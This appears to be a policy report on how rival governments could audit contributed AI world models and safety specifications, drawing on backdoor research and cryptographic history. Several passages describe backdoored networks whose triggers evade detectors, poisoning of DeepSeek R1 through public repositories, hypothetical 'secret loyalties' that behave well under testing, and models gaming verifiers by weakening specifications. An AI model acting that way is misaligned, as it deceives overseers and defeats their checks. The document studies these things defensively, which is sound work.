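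Khilar then tried to defeat the method by adding the detector's score to the training as a penalty. This reduced the detector's success to zero, and the back door still worked every time. A contributor could do the same with any detector it can read about. The method also needs a trusted starting model, which a reviewer will not have if the contributor built its network from scratch.

Some tools examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a simple detector built without using the trigger or any examples of the harmful behaviour. In experimental models, it ranked prompts that set off the hidden behaviour above ordinary ones over 99 per cent of the time. Such a detector could monitor a network in operation and catch the trigger when somebody first uses it. For a vehicle about to move, the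 warning would have to come within a fraction of a second.

A tool may also get close to a trigger without finding it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a search on a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The search produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the back door. A reviewer could use such phrases as clues for further tests.

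Finding the trigger does not show how to remove the behaviour it causes. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers gave language models fixed triggers that made them continue English text in French or German. The researchers found internal features that separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but some of those features did not control the switch in language, so deleting them would have left the back door in place.

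### Evidence from deployed models

The theorems show what a trainer could do, and the experiments used models that researchers had poisoned themselves. There is much less evidence from models in public use. Banerjee and Aarne describe one case, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories. They report that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model, learned from this text and that users could then bypass its safety rules. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, so the case rests largely on the attacker's own account.

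As with secret ciphers, the lack of other cases is only weak evidence that deployed models are clean.

Banerjee and Aarne are most concerned about what they call secret loyalties. An AI system with a secret loyalty would work for whoever had trained it to do so, across many situations and without needing a trigger. It might also behave well whenever it suspected a test, in which case the calculations for random testing would not apply. They judged in June 2026 that models lacked the ability to do this but might soon acquire it. A small network that recognises people is unlikely to have a secret loyalty. The danger would be greater if a contributor supplied a large AI system to write or revise the shared world model.

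### Options for the reviewer

Refusing learned components is the simplest protection, and it has little downside if people can write an adequate replacement by hand. For a cooled plant, a table of measured failure rates may be good enough. But nobody can write rules that reliably recognise a person in a photograph, so a specification without a network might have to leave out any requirement that depends on recognising people, or forbid the vehicle from moving.

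If a reviewer retrains the network from data both sides have agreed on, the contributor cannot write anything directly into the weights. The governments must also agree on the random numbers used in training, since these alone can carry a back door. Each government could pick a secret number and publish its hash, then reveal the number once both hashes are public. If they combine the two numbers with exclusive-or, neither can steer the result as long as the other chose at random.

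Retraining requires computing power, and the contributor has to hand over code and data that it may want to keep secret. Training usually gives slightly different weights each time, so retraining cannot confirm that the contributor's original network was honest, and the reviewer would have to use the new network instead. Poisoned data remains the main danger. The reviewer should collect some of the data independently, or at least choose at random which of the contributor's examples to use. Random selection reduces the number of poisoned examples but does not reliably remove them all. If the contributor supplies 2,500 poisoned documents and the reviewer keeps a random tenth of the data, about 250 will remain.

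The reviewer could instead replace the contributor's network with one that it has audited or built itself. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy AI systems from several developers and use the systems to check each other's work. An attacker would then have to fool every system, which is harder unless they were all trained on the same poisoned public data. Using several systems multiplies the cost of development and testing, and the replacement network may be less accurate. The contributor also has to accept the reviewer's network, and has the same reasons to distrust it.

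Limiting what the network can decide is usually the best choice, because it does not depend on detecting the back door. The specification might let a vehicle move only if both the network and a separately built radar report a clear path. If the network missed one person in 1,000, the radar missed one in 10,000, and their errors were independent, both would miss only one person in ten million. But a trigger could make the network miss every time, so certifiers should count only the radar's miss rate of one in 10,000.

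More generally, the verifier can require the proof to hold for every answer the network could give within fixed limits. If it does, no back door in the network can break the guarantee. However, a safe system may fail this test, as with any model that allows too many outcomes. A trigger could also make the network report people who are not there, which would stop the vehicles. If stopping is dangerous, as it might be for an aircraft, the reviewer has to prove that both answers are safe or keep the network out of the decision.

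## Examining a contributed model before accepting it

No government appears to have reviewed a rival's world model or safety specification, so no established procedure exists. The six steps below draw on the practice of cryptographers and of engineers who work with formal proofs, but nobody has tried them between rival governments. The first two are fairly cheap and help the reviewer decide where to spend money on the rest.

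| Step | Decision | Sign of trouble | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every constant, assumption and definition with its source | Whether to accept an entry without a source | The most influential entries have the weakest sources | Specialists' time |
| 2. Ask what the author of each free choice could know | Which entries to investigate | Only the contributor could have measured a value that decides whether a system passes | Finding people who know the contributor's industry |
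| 3. Rebuild key parts from independent data | Which parts to rebuild | The two models disagree in a way that helps the contributor | Data and experiments, usually the largest expense |
| 4. Test the specification | Which clauses to alter and which unsafe systems to submit | An unsafe system passes, or a safe one fails | Building unsafe systems and containing them |
| 5. Check the checker | How many independent checkers to require | Checkers disagree, or a summary claims more than the formal statement | Computing time and some careful reading |
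| 6. Review each revision as a new contribution | Whether to delay an urgent correction | A small edit changes many results | Repeating earlier work |

### Listing constants, assumptions and definitions

Software can help list a model's assumptions. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks formal proofs that people write in it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) explains that such a checker can list every axiom a proof uses, which exposes assumptions that nobody has justified.

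The list of axioms doesn't include the definitions, which can be just as important. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them, and it defines 2 divided by 0 as 0 too. Suppose a specification stores a temperature as a natural number and requires that 400 minus the temperature never fall below zero. This looks like a limit of 400 degrees, but every temperature satisfies it, even 500, because 400 − 500 equals 0.

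Such slips are common. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems from five sets of formal mathematics problems and their variants. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, and a computer could certify 398 of these as defects, such as a false statement or conditions that could never hold. About half of the certified defects came from a single set with unsound axioms, so the average is a poor guide to any particular project. A reviewer can run such checks in an afternoon, before any specialist starts to read.

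Each entry should cite a source the reviewer can examine, such as a measurement, a publication or a calculation. "Expert judgement" is acceptable if the contributor labels it as such, because the reviewer then knows to test the number. The list should also state what the model leaves out and why.

### What the author of a free choice could know

A reviewer can ask the same questions about a number in a world model as about an unexplained curve coefficient. But the contributor of a world model may also know facts that the reviewer does not. The contributor may have measured a failure rate and published a different one, know exactly where its own AI system would violate a stricter definition, or be able to cause an event that the model treats as rare.

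To decide which entries to investigate, the reviewer can vary each number and rerun the verifier until the verdict changes. In the cooled-plant example, the system stops meeting the specification when the chance of failure in a hot hour exceeds about 0.0001, ten times the contributor's figure. The reviewer therefore needs only good evidence that the rate is below 0.0001, not its exact value. Even that evidence would require about 30,000 hot hours without a failure, or 300 hours on each of 100 test rigs.

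The reviewer should first check entries where a believable change would reverse the verdict and only the contributor has the data. The reviewer should also vary related numbers together, because two changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. If an important entry is too expensive for anyone to test, the reviewer can insist on the worst value the evidence allows.

### Rebuilding key parts

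The people who rebuild a part of the model should not see the contributor's version until they have finished, because they might copy its mistakes. They also need their own data, because if they and the contributor take a failure rate from the same handbook, their agreement is not evidence that the rate is correct.

Once there are two models, the reviewer looks for conditions in which they make very different predictions and runs experiments there. The conditions with the largest gap in percentage points are not always the most useful to test. Suppose the contributor's model of a power grid predicts a blackout in 1 per cent of tests under condition A, and the reviewer's model predicts 10 per cent. Under condition B they predict 45 and 54 per cent. The gap is nine points in both cases, but if the reviewer's model is right, it takes on average about 32 tests under condition A, and about 283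 under condition B, for the results to favour it by a hundred to one.

The closest existing work concerns software. *Specula* (2026) describes AI agents that write formal models of real computer systems and automatically check that each model agrees with the system's code. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) evaluates a method that grades specifications against recordings of the running system's behavior. An outside team can find real errors this way. In *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs*, an AI agent wrote specifications for pKVM, the software that isolates programs from each other on Android devices. This exposed four serious, previously unknown bugs, some of which could leak or corrupt memory.

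All of these projects could compare the model with the system itself. A reviewer of a model of a foreign power grid may have only what the contributor hands over, and the contributor could select recordings that leave out the same events as the model. The reviewer should therefore choose the dates and places of the recordings, or collect some without the contributor's help. If the contributor refuses both, the reviewer can still use the worst-case value or reject that part of the model.

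### Testing the specification

A specification needs testing as well as careful reading. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri 2026) describes a program that should return the elements two lists have in common. Its specification required the answer to have no repeats and to contain only elements found in both lists. Experts had labelled this specification "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic test found the gap by replacing correct answers with wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them.

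A reviewer can test a contributed model by altering the clauses of its specification and rerunning the proof. Replacing a clause's demand with an unrelated one exposes vacuous clauses, as the plant's shutdown rule showed earlier. Tightening a limit step by step shows how much margin the system has. If the proof still passes with an absurd limit, such as zero chance of failure, something is wrong with the model. Removing an assumption shows whether the proof depends on it, and if it does, the reviewer has to find out whether the assumption is true.

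The alternative, which Fonseca and colleagues used on IronFleet, is to leave the specification alone and damage the system. *MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) used 40 kinds of small change to introduce faults into 794 programs with formal specifications. Amaral examined by hand some of the altered programs that still passed and found five weak specifications, about one for every 241 lines of code. A person has to check these programs because some changes don't affect a program's results, so an altered program can pass even when its specification is sound.

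Small worked cases are easier to judge than abstract clauses. In *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, Swamy and Lahiri (2026) had AI agents write short programs that used each of 52 verified algorithms, then try to prove that the programs gave the expected results. Eight algorithms had specifications too weak to support such proofs. One, for adding an item to a table, required the table to stay the same if the addition failed but did not define when failure was allowed. A program that refused every item, even when the table was empty, would have met that specification.

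The reviewer should also submit complete systems known to be unsafe. *Veritas* (2026) did something similar with the official tests that researchers use to grade AI agents. In one collection, 36 of 106 tests gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. In another collection of 146 tests, 33 rejected an agent that did nothing but accepted one that was nearly right. For 24 more, part of the official check passed even the agent that did nothing. Some tests were too strict, but many more were too lenient.

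The most useful unsafe systems to test are those missing a single protection, along with a system that does nothing. A reviewer should also submit some safe systems of its own design, since a contributor may have written the specification to make them fail. The reviewer should run unsafe systems in simulation, isolated from real equipment.

Swamy and Lahiri warn that an author who knows the tests can fit a specification to them, and suggest holding the tests back. A reviewer should likewise keep the tests secret until the contributor has submitted a final text. Revealing a test after that still gives the contributor some information about which attacks the reviewer knows.

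### Proof checkers and compilers

Lean's kernel, a fairly small program that checks every step of a proof, makes the final decision on whether to accept it. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about whole numbers. Both the kernel and nanoda, a separate checker written in another programming language, accepted it. De Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited one bug in the kernel and an unrelated one in a week-old version of nanoda. He and his colleagues published a repair an hour after receiving the report.

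A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the design. Having different authors is not enough, so a reviewer also has to ask whether they worked from the same code. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that another false proof got past both Lean and an independent checker in August. It also lists faults underneath the kernel, in memory management and in a library for large-number arithmetic. The security company Trail of Bits found another weak point, in the code that cuts up text. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently approving a nonsensical proof of that theorem, although the kernel was not at fault.

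A second checker is still well worth having. De Moura reports that OpenAI used an AI system to look for further mistakes in the kernel, and that nanoda caught all the mistakes the system found at that time. But a contributor can write a proof that exploits one bug in each checker, so two checkers protect less well against deliberate exploits than against accidents. The governments should write separate checkers, use different supporting libraries, and keep the software up to date. Whenever somebody finds a bug in a checker, both governments should recheck every certificate that depended on it, which mostly takes computing time.

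An attacker can also corrupt a checker whose source code is flawless. A compiler turns the source code people write into the instructions a computer runs. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler that inserts a back door whenever it compiles the login program. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds the same malicious code to the copy. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source, and nobody who reads the source will find it. A compiler like this could make a proof checker accept one particular false proof.

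Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, described a way to detect the attack with the help of a second, unrelated compiler:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source says, although its instructions will differ from those of the suspect copy.
2. Use this result to compile the same source code again.
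3. Compare the second result with the suspect copy, bit by bit.

If both copies of the compiler come from the same source code, they should produce identical output when they compile it. A match shows that the suspect copy corresponds to its source code, provided that compiling the same code always gives the same output and that the unrelated compiler doesn't contain the same attack. Rival governments are well placed to meet the last condition, since each can supply a compiler that the other did not help build. A match does not show that the source code is sound, so somebody still has to read it.

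### Formal statements and their summaries

Officials will mostly read a summary of what a certificate proves, and the summary may not match the proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the two proofs do not correspond. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch was therefore probably harmless, but no one could have learned that from Lean's approval alone.

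Other mismatches do make a result worthless. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* mentions a project in which a shortcut in a definition let Lean accept 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof.

It also points out that a formal statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people can read them even if nobody can follow the proof. The reviewer can ask specialists who have not seen the contributor's summary to write their own from the formal text, then compare the two. The specialists' summary should cover every definition the statement uses, because "harm" may be defined narrowly several files away from the sentence that mentions it. An unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to reread the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe an AI system that solved an open problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but only because the formal version was weaker than the one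 he intended.

### Revisions

A contributor can weaken an accepted specification with a small edit, and the proofs will usually still pass, because a weaker requirement is easier to meet. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) deals with the same problem in training AI models to write verified programs, where a model could earn its reward by changing the specification or assuming what it was supposed to prove. An audit therefore compares the specification in each submission with the original and looks for new unproved assumptions. A submission that fails the audit gets a penalty even if the verifier accepted it.

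Governments cannot forbid changes, because a world model must be updated as the world changes. They can use the same kind of comparison to check that the contributor has announced every change. The reviewer then reruns all the earlier tests, including those that use unsafe systems, and checks the sources of any new entries. Much of this is automatic if the reviewer has kept the tests. The reviewer should also compare each revision with both the first and the latest accepted versions, because a series of small changes may add up to one that the reviewer would have refused.

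A specification's meaning can change even if its text does not. Lean's shared library of definitions changes constantly, and Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that a problem written for one version may mean something different in another. Both governments should therefore record the exact library versions they reviewed and treat a library update as a revision to the specification.

A full review of an urgent correction could leave a known danger in place for months. The reviewer could temporarily accept a change that only makes the rules stricter, but a stricter rule may be aimed at the reviewer's own systems. Suspending the affected certificates is safer if both sides can manage without the systems they cover for a while.

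### How many defects remain

A reviewer who has found many defects will want to know how many are left. Biologists have a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose two teams examine a model separately. Team A finds 20 defects and team B finds 15, including 10 that team A also found. Team B has found half of the defects that team A found. If it is equally good at finding the defects that team A missed, its 15 defects are half of the total, so the model has about 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the number of defects both teams found, here 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the teams have found 25 different defects, so about five remain to be found.

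The estimate is rough. If the teams had eight defects in common instead of ten, the estimate of remaining defects would be about ten, and with 12 in common it would be only two. The formula also assumes that the teams work independently and that all defects are equally easy to find, which is rarely true. Suppose a model has 40 defects, ten of them so obvious that both teams find them. Team A finds ten of the other 30 and team B finds five, including two that both find by chance. The teams again report 20 and 15 defects, but now with 12 in common, so the formula gives a total of 25 instead of 40.

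Planted defects are an extreme case because a contributor will try to put them where neither team will look. Defects that neither team can find do not affect any of the three counts. If the contributor had added three such defects to the first example, the teams would still have reported 20, 15 and ten, and the estimate of undiscovered defects would still have been five when there were eight. A reviewer can use the formula to learn that a model needs more work, but a low estimate is not evidence that the model has no planted defects.

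If two AI auditors report mostly the same defects, they may have found nearly all of them, or they may both be missing the same ones because their training was similar. A reviewer could test the auditors by having a third team hide flaws in a copy of the model and counting how many the auditors find. This only measures how well they find the kinds of flaws the third team thought of.

### AI systems as authors and auditors

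AI systems can now do much of this work, but they write formal specifications unreliably. In *Verus-SpecGym*, the leading models wrote faithful specifications for 50 to 78 per cent of the tasks. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only 28 per cent for the best model tested, which dates from late 2025. That figure understates the model's ability, because a specification counted only if an AI model could also prove that it accepted a set of correct examples. The best model at such proofs completed them for only 30 per cent of specifications that human experts had written.

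Results are also poor when the AI works from a faulty program. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, each of three models wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of 903 incorrect programs, though the researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examined specifications that Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, had written as part of a larger task in which nobody checked whether they were useful. A blind audit rejected 63.6 per cent of them. The same procedure found almost no defects in specifications built through a careful process, so how people use the AI seems to matter a great deal.

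AI auditors find many flaws but also raise many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 92 problems by asking whether each formal statement had any of six kinds of error. It detected 91 per cent of the errors, but only 24 per cent of its warnings were correct. Given its overall accuracy of 54.6 per cent, these figures imply that it raised a warning in about half the cases where nothing was wrong.

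This would be a serious burden in a large model with few flaws. If 100 of 10,000 clauses were flawed, an auditor with the same error rates would miss nine of them and flag the other 91 along with more than 5,000 sound ones. People would then have to read about half the model to find those 91.

A reviewer can eliminate many false alarms by requiring a demonstration of each suspected defect. In *Veritas*, one AI agent reports suspected defects and a second tries to refute them, and the published counts include only defects confirmed by a test submission. *Vero* accepts a formal proof that a specification is impossible to satisfy. But nobody can demonstrate in this way that a definition of harm is too narrow, because that depends on what the two governments want the word to mean. AI systems are also poor judges of their own work. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three wrong statements that survived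 several rounds of checking by the AI that wrote them, until a person found counterexamples.

These tools give the reviewer an advantage in finding honest mistakes, because they make testing and rebuilding much easier. The advantage is less clear for planted flaws, because a contributor can run the same auditors on its own model before submitting it and keep changing the flaw until they no longer detect it. If each version had a 9 per cent chance of getting past the auditor, the contributor would be more likely than not to succeed within eight attempts. The contributor can also use AI to attack the checker. Openwall (2026) quotes de Moura as saying, "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

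The reviewer's one lasting advantage is that it can search again later. A contributor in 2026 cannot test its flaw against the auditors of 2028, so a reviewer should repeat the search whenever much better tools appear. But better tools will not reveal a foreign plant's true failure rate if the contributor controls the data. None of these studies tested whether AI auditors can find flaws that a well-funded expert had hidden in a world model, so any overall verdict is partly a guess.

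### Deciding what to do about a finding

A reviewer who finds a flaw often cannot tell whether somebody planted it. The false Collatz proof shows how hard this can be even when everyone cooperates. The proof matched a bug in nanoda that someone else had reported and the developers had fixed shortly before. Kumar thinks this was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI had seen the report. A foreign government with no access to the contributor's records has little hope of settling such a question when the people involved cannot.

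The reviewer's first response should depend on how dangerous the flaw is. The reviewer can ask for a correction and suspend any certificate that depends on the flawed part. Before accepting the contributor's correction, the reviewer should also search the surrounding parts again, because a planted flaw may be one of several, and an honest mistake may have come from a misunderstanding that affected other clauses. Recording every flaw and which side it would have helped may eventually reveal a pattern.

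Reporting a flaw can give away secrets. The reviewing government may know a facility's true failure rate only because it has a spy there, or may have found the flaw using an attack method that nobody else knows. For a similar reason, IBM's designers could not explain the DES tables.

To get a flaw corrected without explaining how they found it, the reviewer could look for a public experiment that would expose the flaw, ask for wider safety margins throughout that part of the model, or include the important change in a long list of minor ones. None of these methods is perfect, and a clever contributor may still work out which change mattered. An unexplained request also puts the reviewer in the NSA's position of asking a rival to accept a change without a reason, and the contributor would be entitled to suspect a back door.

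A reviewer that finds a flaw may also prefer to say nothing. If the contributor has certified its power grid against the flawed model, the reviewer knows of a weakness in a rival's grid. It could protect its own systems and keep the flaw secret for use in a future conflict. Its intelligence agencies would probably favor this, just as they keep some software flaws secret to use them. This is risky because others can find the flaw or steal it. In 2017 someone published NSA hacking tools, including one that exploited a Windows flaw the agency had kept to itself. Within weeks the WannaCry attack used that tool to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

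Reviewers are more tempted to keep a flaw secret if their agency has to both find flaws for defence and exploit them abroad, as the NSA does. A government that wants its reviewers to report what they find should put them in a separate body whose job is safety. The other side cannot easily check that the reviewers are separate, so even an honest contributor has a reason to withhold details of its power grid or plants. A refusal to hand over data is therefore weaker evidence of a planted flaw than it may seem, though the reviewer still cannot verify that part of the model without the data.

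## Rules of adoption that reduce the need for trust

Even a thorough review can miss a planted flaw, and refusing every doubtful part could prevent an agreement both governments want. The governments can also agree on rules that limit the harm from an undetected flaw. Cryptographers, arms inspectors and aviation regulators already use such rules, though apparently nobody has applied them to a world model shared by rivals.

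### Constants that both governments choose

Two governments may need a random number that neither controls, for instance to generate a constant. They can use the method suggested earlier for training a network. Each government publishes a hash of a secret number, and once both hashes are public, they reveal the numbers and combine them by exclusive-or. Cryptographers call this commit-and-reveal, and Manuel Blum described an early version in 1981 as a way to toss a coin by telephone. Each secret number should have 256 bits, and each government should hash its name together with its number.

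With four-bit numbers, government A might pick 1011 and government B 0110, which combine to 1101. If B picks at random, all 16 of its possible numbers are equally likely. Combining A's 1011 with each of them gives each of the 16 possible results exactly once, so every result is equally likely, and the same holds for any other number A might pick. The argument also works with the roles reversed, so the result is random as long as at least one government picks at random, and each government can guarantee this by doing so itself.

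The real numbers have to be long because anyone could hash all 16 four-bit numbers and see which one matched. Without the names, B could publish A's hash as its own, wait for A to reveal its number, and then reveal the same one. B would then have forced the result to be zero, because any number combined with itself by exclusive-or gives zero.

The governments also have to use the shared number correctly. To make a new Q for Dual EC, they should hash the number to a point on the curve. If they multiplied P by the number instead, everyone would know the e in Q = eP and could use the back door.

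The party that reveals its number last has an advantage. Once A has revealed its number, B can work out the result before revealing its own. If B dislikes the result, it can claim a computer fault and ask to start again. If half of all results would suit B, one retry raises its chance of getting one from 50 to 75 per cent. If B is instead hoping for a constant with a weakness that affects one in a million, a retry only raises its chance to about two in a million. The advantage therefore matters more when governments draw lots to choose which of two plants to inspect than when they generate a curve.

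Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot completely remove this advantage just by exchanging more messages. But they can make it useless by putting the combined number through a calculation that takes hours on any known computer and giving both sides only minutes to reveal their numbers. B then cannot know the result before it has to decide whether to reveal.

The developers of the digital currency Zcash used a related method in 2016, when six people jointly generated its constants. Anyone who had all six secrets could have forged coins, so the system was safe if at least one person destroyed theirs. Such a procedure requires few resources, but it only helps where any random number will do. Governments cannot use it to set the failure rate of a plant, because that number can't be chosen at random.

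### Open competitions

A competition lets reviewers compare several designs, whereas ISO could only accept or refuse Speck. NIST held one to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the successor to DES. It invited designs in 1997 and accepted 15 candidates, whose designers had a strong reason to look for faults in each other's work. Rivals attacked Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where its designers presented it. In 2000 NIST picked Rijndael, by the Belgians Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who had explained their design choices. An informal poll at the last conference had also favoured it.

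A competition makes it harder for one contributor to get a flawed design adopted, but an organiser that secretly knows a weakness in one of five good finalists can still choose that one. Competitors may also share a mistake. NIST's evaluation assumed that table lookups take the same time whatever the data, but in 2005 Bernstein recovered an AES key from a server by measuring how long it took to respond.

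A more recent competition was for post-quantum cryptography, methods that run on ordinary computers but are meant to resist attacks by quantum ones. The process began in 2016 and produced three standards in August 2024, according to *Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a page from NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE. NIST held six public conferences on the subject between 2018 and 2025 and is still running a separate process for additional signature methods.

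One candidate in that second process, HAWK, shows the strength and weakness of open review. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May 2026 HAWK was the only lattice-based design among the nine that NIST advanced to the third round. An Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model then found a much faster attack. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, then published the attack in July and notified NIST's public mailing list. The designers later withdrew HAWK, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). NIST therefore avoided standardising it, but human reviewers had missed the attack for about three years.

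For AI safety, a competition would suit specifications and verification software better than models of the world. Teams from ten countries could propose definitions of harm and look for gaps in each other's definitions, but they could not usefully compete to model a power grid if only one government has the data. Competitions are also slow. AES took almost five years and the first post-quantum standards took eight, and a model of a fast-changing industry would be out of date by then.

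### Separate parameters on equal terms

Governments can share a design without sharing all its constants. With Dual EC, for example, two computers can communicate even if their random-number generators use different points. Each country could easily have generated its own point Q, but the certification rule made this option unattractive. An agreement therefore needs to let a system with locally chosen parameters get the same certificate, after the same tests and at the same price.

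Other constants have to match, such as the elliptic curve two computers use to agree on a key. The computers can still support several curves and choose one when they connect, and a specification published in 2021 describes how to use China's own ciphers and curve in TLS. Supporting several options means more software to write and test.

In a world model, the governments could share the equations for a cooled plant while each supplied its own failure rates. A false rate from the contributor would then affect only its own certificates. But each government would have to decide whether to accept certificates based on the other's rates. Local rates would also need protection against the kind of substitution that Juniper suffered, so each government could publish a hash of its approved parameters to let operators detect changes.

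### Passing under both models

For systems that could harm both countries, the governments could require a certificate under each side's own model. A flaw that the contributor planted to let an unsafe system through would then do no harm if the reviewer's model caught the problem.

This protection means that more safe systems are rejected. If each model wrongly rejects 10 per cent of safe systems and the errors are independent, 81 per cent of safe systems pass both (0.9 × 0.9), so the rule rejects 19 per cent. With five governments, it would reject 41 per cent. If two models made exactly the same errors, the figure would stay at 10 per cent, but models that similar may also miss the same dangers.

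Double checking also gives each government a veto. A government could exaggerate a danger in its own model and so block every system its rival builds. The agreement could require a government that rejects a system to describe the events that would lead to harm, so that both sides can examine or test them. This would expose many false rejections, though not those that depend on rare events or secret data.

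Aviation has a precedent for independent review. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the European regulator did its own review before letting the model fly again, instead of relying on its American counterpart. The two regulators were close partners and had long accepted each other's work. Rivals would have more reason to do their own reviews and would probably take longer to settle a disagreement.

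### Equipment that neither side controls

A sound model is of little use if the sensors or computers that apply it are rigged. Nuclear disarmament researchers have a similar problem. Inspectors want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but its owner cannot let them see detailed measurements because these would reveal the design. The usual solution is an instrument that takes the measurements and shows only a green or red light. The owner worries that the instrument secretly records the measurements, and the inspectors worry that it is rigged to always show green.

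Britain and Norway began to develop such a device together in 2007, so that each could examine the parts and the design. Alternatively, the owner can build several identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take the others home to dismantle. If the owner rigs one copy out of ten, there is a 10 per cent chance that the inspectors use it for the measurement and a 90 per cent chance that they take it apart. If the owner rigs more than one, the inspectors are certain to take home at least one rigged copy.

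The two sides could use commit-and-reveal to pick the copy. Revealing last is a serious advantage here, because one retry would raise the owner's chance of success from 10 to 19 per cent.

The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a rigged copy, which is hard with modern chips. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser therefore built a prototype around a processor from the 1970s, which is simple enough to inspect and was made long before anyone thought of using it for this purpose. A small proof checker could perhaps run on such a chip, but only slowly. Governments could more easily use the random method for temperature sensors and test rigs, where the main cost is building spares.

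### Revisions and the right to withdraw

Once both governments have accepted a specification, neither should be able to change it alone. But if both must sign every change, a government that introduced a flaw can block its correction. The agreement can address this by letting either government immediately suspend its own use of any part it no longer trusts, while still requiring both to sign changes to the text.

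A right to suspend works only if the government has an alternative. NIST and the ANSI group kept the Dual EC points partly because products already used them. To avoid the same pressure, a reviewing government should keep an earlier accepted version or a simpler set of rules ready, and test it regularly. It could also accept each part for a fixed period, after which the contributor must justify keeping that part.

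Withdrawal from the whole agreement is a last resort. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows a member to leave with three months' notice if it explains what extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea used this clause to announce its withdrawal in 2003. A government that wants to deploy an unsafe AI system could use a similar clause to leave, or threaten to leave in order to win a concession. But without a right to withdraw, a cautious government might never accept a rival's specification.

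### NIST's reforms and its continued influence

NIST changed its procedures after the Dual EC affair. In 2016 it published a new account of how it develops cryptographic standards that committed it to openness, public comment and clearer acknowledgement of the NSA's contributions. The post-quantum process, with its public submissions and conferences, followed these rules more closely than the 2005 process had, though some of NIST's discussions remained private.

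It had also become much harder for NIST to make unexplained changes. In 2013 it proposed lowering some security margins of Keccak, the hash function that had won its latest competition, to make the function faster. Keccak's designers defended the idea, and it may have been technically sound, but after the Snowden reports other cryptographers no longer trusted NIST enough to accept it. They protested, and NIST kept the original margins.

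Even so, NIST remains the main source of cryptographic standards used around the world. Kostyuk and Landau attribute this partly to its technical abilities and its 15 years of cooperation with academic cryptographers before the scandal. They also considered whether European bodies or non-governmental groups could replace it, and concluded in 2022 that no credible alternative had emerged.

A contributor's record of open work gives a reviewer some evidence that its next standard will be sound, but the lack of an alternative does not. A government that depends on a single contributor for its world models may have to keep using them after it discovers a planted flaw, so it should pay for a second source while it still trusts the first.

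### Post-quantum methods alone or in hybrids

The most active dispute over NIST's standards since then is about how to introduce the post-quantum ones. A connection can use a new method alone or combine it with an older one in a scheme called a hybrid. In a hybrid, the two computers agree on one key with, for example, Curve25519 and another with ML-KEM, then hash both to make the final key. If the software combines the keys properly, an attacker has to break both methods.

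Hybrids have already been useful. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE, a post-quantum method, together with an elliptic curve on real connections. Three years later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE in about an hour on one processor core. The elliptic curve still protected any traffic recorded during the test.

Bernstein has accused the NSA of trying to remove this protection. He argues that the agency uses its purchasing power to promote ML-KEM used alone, and he compares this to how it promoted Dual EC. He opposes standardisation of that option by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS. In 2022 he sued NIST for records of the NSA's role in the post-quantum process. In 2023 he claimed that NIST had exaggerated the security of the smallest version of ML-KEM by multiplying two figures for the work an attack requires when it should have added them.

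NIST rejected the claim about its calculation and said the smallest version met its target. It also allows hybrids. The NSA says it is confident in the new methods and does not require hybrids for national security systems, because they add complexity. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) treats hybrids as a temporary measure, while the German and French agencies have recommended them. Supporters of the IETF proposal reply that it forces nobody to give up hybrids.

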